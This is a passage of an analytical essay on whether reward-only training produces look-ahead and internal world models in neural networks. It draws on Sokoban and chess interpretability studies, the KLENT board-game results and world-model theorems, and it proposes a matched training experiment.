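Their later circuit work weakens that conclusion. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers removed the suppressing weights, both stayed active. So the network can hold two alternatives at once and select one, which amounts to a simple form of internal search over the routes of a single box.

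However, the agent evaluates routes crudely. It loses points for each step, but the activations in its path channels do not measure a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two halves meet sooner, which gives it more time to suppress the other. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent has learned a procedure that usually finds the better plan without calculating how much reward each plan would bring.

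Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless present the agent as an existing example of a *mesa-optimiser*, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The claim about reward and internal models needs only a weaker description. Reward alone produced a network that builds plans several dozen steps long, using partial knowledge of what its actions do, and acts on them.

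### What else could have produced the planning

The network's architecture is the most important remaining confound. Sokoban's rules are local, since a push moves a box to the neighbouring square, and the network's weights connect each square to its neighbours. A convolutional layer can learn "one square to the right" with little more than a single large weight. Running the same layers repeatedly then extends a route with no further learning. Guez and colleagues did not build in a planner, but they deliberately chose networks that could learn one. The LSTM with no grid, trained on the same reward, solved far fewer levels and gained nothing from extra time.

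Bush and colleagues examined other networks to see how much of this structure was necessary, including a 24-block ResNet that has no memory and runs each layer only once. Its one-square probes improved from layer to layer, peaking at about layer 10 for boxes and layer 16 for the agent's path. Interventions worked well at the first layer, though the researchers had to make the probe vectors four times as large. In two of four example levels, a complete plan had formed by the tenth layer. So an agent can learn to plan in Sokoban without memory or repeated layers. But the ResNet is also a grid of local connections, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

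Guez's group trained some DRC networks on reward and others to imitate an expert's moves. In both cases the larger network generalised better than the smaller one, but the group compared only the networks' performance. Probing both kinds for plans would show whether the same architecture learns to plan equally well from reward and from a teacher. This could help to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training signal.

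The game itself is another confound. Sokoban has one player, no chance events and a fully visible board, so a plan can be a fixed path. In chess, a plan has to cover several possible replies because the opponent makes every other move. Sokoban's targets are also visible from the start, so an agent can search backwards from them. A chess player aiming for checkmate must first work out what the final position might look like, so there is no obvious square from which to search backwards.

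The reward is also more informative than a chess result, because the agent earns a point for each box it places, long before it completes a level. These points can mislead the agent, as in the corridor, but they also help it learn early in training that pushing boxes onto targets is worthwhile. An agent rewarded only for completing the level might take much longer to start planning, or might never start.

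The training levels also matter. All 900,000 are the same size, have the same number of boxes and come from one generating program. They vary enough that memorising solutions is useless, but are similar enough for one planning procedure to work on nearly all of them. When Guez and colleagues trained agents on only 1,000 levels, the agents solved a smaller share even of those. The researchers suggest that a large set contains levels of every difficulty, so the agent can start with easy ones, whereas with a small set it may never solve the harder ones and so never learn from them. With 10,000 levels, the gap in the share solved between training levels and new ones was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for a smaller version. Reward produced planning here with the help of a suitable network and a very large set of suitable problems.

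Most of the evidence also comes from closely related experiments. The two groups that looked inside the agents used the same design and the same collection of levels, and they share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of the same kind of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, which is also a grid with local rules. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

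### Board games learned from results alone

Two-player games remove some of these confounds and are closer to chess. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes KLENT, an agent that learns five board games from scratch by playing against itself, with no tree search. A reverse-KL penalty limits how much each update changes the policy. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a chess network through self-play without search, but it had first learned from search results.

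The five games are Animal Shogi (a tiny version of Japanese chess), Gardner Chess (chess on a 5 × 5 board), Othello, Hex and Go on a 9 × 9 board. The paper compares how quickly KLENT and search-based agents improve for a given number of *simulator evaluations*, or uses of the program that plays out the rules. KLENT was about as efficient as the search-based agents in Animal Shogi and Gardner Chess, and considerably more efficient in Othello, Hex and Go.

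KLENT's advantage was clearer in games with more legal moves. Animal Shogi has 7.5 on average and Gardner Chess 9.5, compared with 42.3 in 9 × 9 Go and 90.6 in Hex. One possible reason is that a search needs many evaluations for every move it makes, and the more legal moves there are, the more evaluations it needs to learn anything useful about them. The measure therefore favours agents that don't search. It does not show which kind of agent would be stronger after unlimited training, and full chess is a much larger game than any of the five.

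Still, the result contrasts with a 2019 experiment in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, which replaced MuZero's training with a standard model-free method and removed the search. On Ms. Pac-Man, the new agent learned much more slowly than MuZero and reached a far lower final score. In Sokoban, however, DRC agents outperform MuZero, according to Bush and colleagues. How much worse an agent performs without search seems to depend heavily on the game, the network and the learning method.

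KLENT's results cover strength and speed of learning, so they don't show whether its networks look ahead. No one seems to have published tests of this. Such tests would be well worth running, because KLENT makes it practical to train matching networks with and without search targets, the comparison that is missing for Leela.

Gardner Chess would be the natural place to start, because both kinds of agent learn it about equally efficiently, so it should be possible to match the two networks for strength. Researchers could then run the third-move tests used on Leela on both networks. Any difference in look-ahead would be hard to attribute to a difference in playing strength.

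Researchers could also compare concepts in Hex, because Lovering and colleagues have already built tests for an AlphaZero-style agent. Those tests would need adapting because they use a 9 × 9 board and KLENT learned on a larger one. It had an average of 90.6 legal moves, and a 9 × 9 board has only 81 cells.

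## How much the chess findings should count

People who cite look-ahead in Leela's network may have any of three claims in mind:

- The *capacity claim*: a feed-forward network, which computes its output in one pass, can hold look-ahead, and gradient descent can find it.
- The *imitation claim*: training a network to imitate a planner's answers is enough to produce look-ahead.
- The *reward claim*: training on reward alone produces look-ahead.

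The chess findings support the capacity and imitation claims well, but they add very little to the case for the reward claim.

### Capacity, imitation and reward

Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof, because one network is enough to show that something is possible. They also describe the look-ahead as learned "in the wild", meaning that nobody trained the network specifically to demonstrate it. Earlier studies had mostly found learned algorithms in small networks that researchers had trained on simple tasks for that purpose.

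The phrase is easy to misread. T82 learned to look ahead outside the laboratory, but it learned from the results of a program that looks ahead, much as someone living in Paris picks up French outside the classroom but from people who speak it.

For the same reason, T82 is good evidence for the imitation claim. The evidence isn't perfectly clean, because T82 also learned to predict game results and received some of the geometry of chess in its input. The 270-million-parameter transformer that learned only from Stockfish's evaluations would be cleaner evidence. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles T82 in architecture and strength, so it may also look ahead, but they did not examine it.

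The weak version of the reward claim is that reward alone has produced planning at least once. The Sokoban agent is far better evidence for this than any chess network. Bush and colleagues present it as the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan. But when they compare their work with the chess study, they say only that Jenner's group found look-ahead without investigating a wider capacity to plan. They don't mention that the chess network was trained on search results, so a reader could conclude that the two studies differ only in how much planning they found.

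Other authors also group networks that learned from different signals. Richens and colleagues cite Li's Othello network as evidence that model-free agents may learn implicit world models, although it learned to predict moves and never received a reward. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised plans with the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model that developed its reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning. But a language model first learns to predict human text, which contains a lot of written-out reasoning, so reward is not the only possible source of its self-correction either.

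The dispute is mostly about the strong version of the reward claim, that training on reward alone *tends* to produce look-ahead in games where it helps.

### An example with made-up numbers

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a finding favours a claim. It is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the finding if the claim is false. We multiply the odds we gave the claim before the finding by this ratio to get the odds we should give it afterwards. The probabilities below are illustrative.

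| Finding | Probability if the reward claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | A belief of 20% becomes | A belief of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead in a search-trained network | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% | 53% |
| Look-ahead in a reward-only agent | 0.7 | 0.05 | 14 | 78% | 93% |

The 0.8 is high because search targets could produce look-ahead even if reward alone could not. We should therefore expect the finding either way, so it is very weak evidence about what reward alone can do. It would take 23 independent findings of this kind to outweigh one look-ahead result from a reward-only agent. The findings in T82 and BT4 aren't independent, since the same project trained both networks on search results. Once we know that T82 looks ahead, we should expect BT4 to do so too, whether or not reward alone can produce look-ahead.

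The chess study was a reasonable test of the reward claim, but it could have provided stronger evidence against the claim than for it. With the same numbers, the probability of failing to find look-ahead is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so that result would have halved the odds that the claim is true. A network that can't learn to look ahead even when trained on search results is unlikely to learn it from reward alone.

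The ratio of 14 may not apply to the Sokoban agent. It is based on a 0.05 chance that a reward-only agent would look ahead if the reward claim were false. But the Sokoban agent's grid of local connections suits the puzzle so well that it might learn to plan even if reward rarely produces planning elsewhere. If we raise that chance to 0.35, the ratio falls to 2. The Sokoban result is close to decisive for the weak version of the reward claim but much less so for the strong one.

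### Three views of the chess evidence

Some readers will say that the chess networks are *no evidence* for the reward claim, because a planner supplied their training targets. The example can be turned into a test of this view. Suppose the reward claim covers networks like T82. It can then be true only if the capacity claim is true. Suppose also that a search-trained network looks ahead with probability e if the capacity claim is true, and never if it is false. If q is the probability of the capacity claim given that the reward claim is false, the likelihood ratio is

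e / (q · e) = 1/q.

The numbers in the table correspond to e = 0.9 and q = 8/9. If someone was already certain that such networks can learn look-ahead, q is 1, so the chess findings are no evidence for the reward claim. The ratio is 2 for someone who would have given the capacity claim only a 50% chance if the reward claim were false.

Before 2024, it was too early to be certain that networks learn to search. When Jenner introduced the work in a post, one of the project's stated aims was to find out whether learned search "happens naturally". Jenner chose chess as a game that favours search without guaranteeing it. The findings are now much less surprising, so they add much less than they once could to the claim that reward alone produces internal models.

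The view that they are *weak evidence* has a second argument in its favour, which the formula leaves out. The reward claim involves two steps:

- Reward alone can bring a network to a high level of play.
- Networks that reach this level look ahead.

The chess findings support the link between strong play and look-ahead, but they don't show whether reward can produce strong play. T82 could have met its targets using only rules of thumb, but apparently did not. This partly supports Jenner's initial expectation, which was based on the network's strength and not on how it was trained, although an equally strong network trained differently might rely more on rules of thumb. Jenner and colleagues also caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. If we lower the 0.8 in the table to 0.6 to allow for the link between strong play and look-ahead, the ratio is still only 1.5.

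A more ambitious view is that the chess findings are nearly as good evidence as findings from reward-only agents. On this view, search is just a powerful way to improve a policy, as Grill and colleagues' mathematical result suggests, so a network trained on search results has still been selected for winning. For this to be right, the 0.8 would have to fall to about 0.06, meaning that search targets would almost never produce look-ahead if reward alone could not.

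That is hard to believe, because search can work out the consequences of moves nobody has played and strongly favor a move the network has almost ruled out. The view fits T82 especially badly, because T82 took no part in the training loop.

The argument better supports a broader claim, that selection for good play produces look-ahead when the learner can use a simulator and a search. AlphaZero supports that claim. But the planner is more than a detail of the training method if the question is what happens without one.

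Of the three views, "weak evidence" is the most accurate, and for anyone who already accepts the capacity claim the evidence is very weak.

### What follows from ability alone

The theorem by Richens and colleagues might establish the link between ability and internal structure without any need to study individual networks. It applies to any sufficiently capable agent, "regardless of the details of its training and architecture", under the following assumptions:

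- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- The agent accepts goals made of up to n sub-goals. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

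An example shows how an observer can extract a model from such an agent. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door with probability P = 0.7, and the observer does not know P. The observer gives the robot the goal of pressing one of two buttons and then pulling the lever ten times. The robot succeeds if it presses the left button and the door opens *at most* k times, or if it presses the right button and the door opens *more than* k times.

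The probability of at most six openings is 35%, and of at most seven, 62%. The best possible robot therefore presses the right button when k is 6 or less and the left button when k is 7 or more. An observer who never watches the door can repeat the question for every k, see the robot switch at seven out of ten, and estimate P at 0.7.

Pressing the wrong button at k = 7 would lower the robot's chance of success from 62% to 38%, a failure rate of 0.38 relative to the best robot. The same mistake at k = 6 would lower it even more. Any robot with a failure rate below 0.38 must therefore switch at the same point as the best robot.

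Longer goals can make up for even more frequent failure. When P is 0.5, the theorem's bound guarantees the same accuracy for an agent with δ = 0.9 and goals made up of 501 sub-goals as for an optimal agent whose goals have 51.

Real agents often succeed at some goals and fail completely at others, which violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and still recovered its transition probabilities with a low average error. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires only good *average* performance and allows the agent to choose at random. For example, if an agent's average failure rate is 5% on tests with 400 attempts each, the average error is at most about 0.16, plus a small term inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

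Some limit on failure is still necessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that an agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin. Its failure rate would never exceed one half, and we could learn nothing about the environment from its choices.

These proofs use only the agent's choices and how often it succeeds, so they apply equally to agents trained on reward, search results or human demonstrations. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine what any particular kind of training contributed. It supports the claim about reward only if someone first shows that reward alone can produce an agent with the required abilities.

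The theorem also does not show that the agent looks ahead. An observer could recover the same model from a huge table listing the right first action for every goal, even though a table does not look ahead.

### A network with only one goal

The theorem is hard to apply to Leela's network because the proof works by giving the agent one goal after another, and the network has no input for a goal. It can't be told, for example, to get a knight to g6 at most six times in ten. A plain-language summary of the theorem, *General agents need world models*, does compare the agent to a chess player, who needs a mental model of the board, the moves and the opponent.

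One could reply that winning is really many goals, since some positions call for attacking the king and others for promoting a pawn. Changing the position can indeed partly substitute for changing the goal. For example, an observer who doesn't know how bishops move might notice that the network plays the knight sacrifice when there is no black bishop on d2 but avoids it when there is one. The observer could then infer that a bishop on d2 somehow interferes with the mate.

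The inference covers only facts that affect the network's choice of move. If a position is winning however the bishop moves, we may learn nothing about bishops from the network's choice. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states if the difference never affects whether it meets its goals. Winning at chess depends on many differences, but only those that affect which move is best.

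Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much a single goal can reveal. They consider an observer who initially knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, and who then learns which action is best in every state for one particular reward. There are mⁿ possible policies. They prove that each is the best policy in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which one is best provides exactly

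n log₂ m

bits of information. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full description of that environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities, so an optimal policy for one reward provides about one-fortieth of a bit for each.

The formula does not apply exactly to chess, where the number of legal moves varies and several moves may win. But it illustrates the difference between one goal and many. An agent with a single goal must contain some information about its environment, but that information may be a tiny part of a full model.

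Chess also violates two of the theorem's other assumptions:

- *Every state is reachable from every other.* Captures break this assumption, which, as Nayebi explains, lets the agent carry out the tests from any starting point. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, replace this assumption with one that lets the environment start again, as a new game does. Their agent must still be optimal for a rich class of goals.
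- *Transition probabilities never change.* If we treat the opponent as part of the environment, these probabilities describe how the opponent replies. In self-play, the opponent changes as the network learns.

Resetting the game might solve the problem of captured pieces, and a fixed opponent would solve the problem of changing replies. The single goal is a harder problem to solve, and it applies equally to an agent trained on reward alone. If the agent is rewarded only for winning, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent contains a model of chess.

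### A matched experiment

Researchers could test the reward claim in chess more directly by training the same type of network on different signals. Bush and colleagues call for work on how architecture and the environment affect the emergence of planning, but for Leela, the training signal most needs testing.

Part of the experiment already exists. Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformers both on human moves (Maia-3) and on Leela's search results (Leela-CF). The architecture is a good choice because it learns the geometry of the board, whereas T82's designers supplied part of it. But Maia-3 is less than half the size of Leela-CF and also receives the players' ratings. Monroe and colleagues did not run the look-ahead tests on either. A proper comparison would use networks of the same size with the same inputs, trained on four signals:

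- **Visit counts** from a full tree search.
- **Shallow search**, in which the program can look only two moves ahead.
- **Human moves.**
- **Results alone**, in which the network plays itself without search and learns from wins, draws and losses.

The shallow search should run inside a training loop like AlphaZero's, with a value network that learns from the results of games. A two-move search never reaches the third move of the knight sacrifice. If the policy network still learned to represent that move, the information could not have come from the search tree. It could have come through the value network, which would have learned it from results.

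The networks must be compared at equal strength, because a stronger network might look ahead more whatever it learned from. The researchers could save copies of each network throughout training and select copies with the same rating when playing without search. Monroe and colleagues played 200 games between each pair of programs and got margins of error of about 37 Elo points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 2,700 games per pair. The networks should also be equally good at puzzles, since training BT4 on puzzle solutions made it better at puzzles but much weaker in games.

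The look-ahead tests would need some changes:

- Each network will probably use different attention heads, so the researchers would have to search for the equivalent of L12H12 in each one.
- Training on results can push a network's probabilities towards 0 and 1, which would exaggerate any change in log odds. It would be fairer to divide the effect of patching the third move's square by the full difference between the original and altered positions.
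- All the networks should face the same puzzles. Using only puzzles that every network solves would make the results easier to compare, but might leave too many easy ones.
- The researchers should train several networks on each signal, because look-ahead might vary from one run to the next.

The two readings of the chess findings make different predictions for networks of equal strength.

| Training signal | If look-ahead was selected by performance | If look-ahead was copied from search |
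|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Strong look-ahead | Strong look-ahead |
| Shallow search | About as strong | Weak from the third move onward |
| Human moves | About as strong | Limited to how far the players look ahead |
| Results alone | About as strong | Little or none |

Researchers have effectively studied only one of the four networks, the one trained on visit counts, and evidence from it can't distinguish the readings. A network trained on game results alone would be the most informative. If it looked ahead as much as the others, the finding should get a likelihood ratio closer to 14 than to 1.1, and the evidence would come from chess itself.

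If both readings are partly right, the network trained on results alone might improve very slowly and show no look-ahead for a long time, but look ahead as much as the other networks once it played as well as they did.

The network trained by reward alone might also never catch up. The researchers could then compare the networks only at the level it had reached, where rules of thumb might be enough for all of them. If none of them looked ahead at that level, the experiment would show that reward alone had failed to produce strong play with that network and that amount of training, but not whether strong play without a search teacher requires look-ahead. The claim that reward alone produces internal models also depends on reward alone producing strong play.
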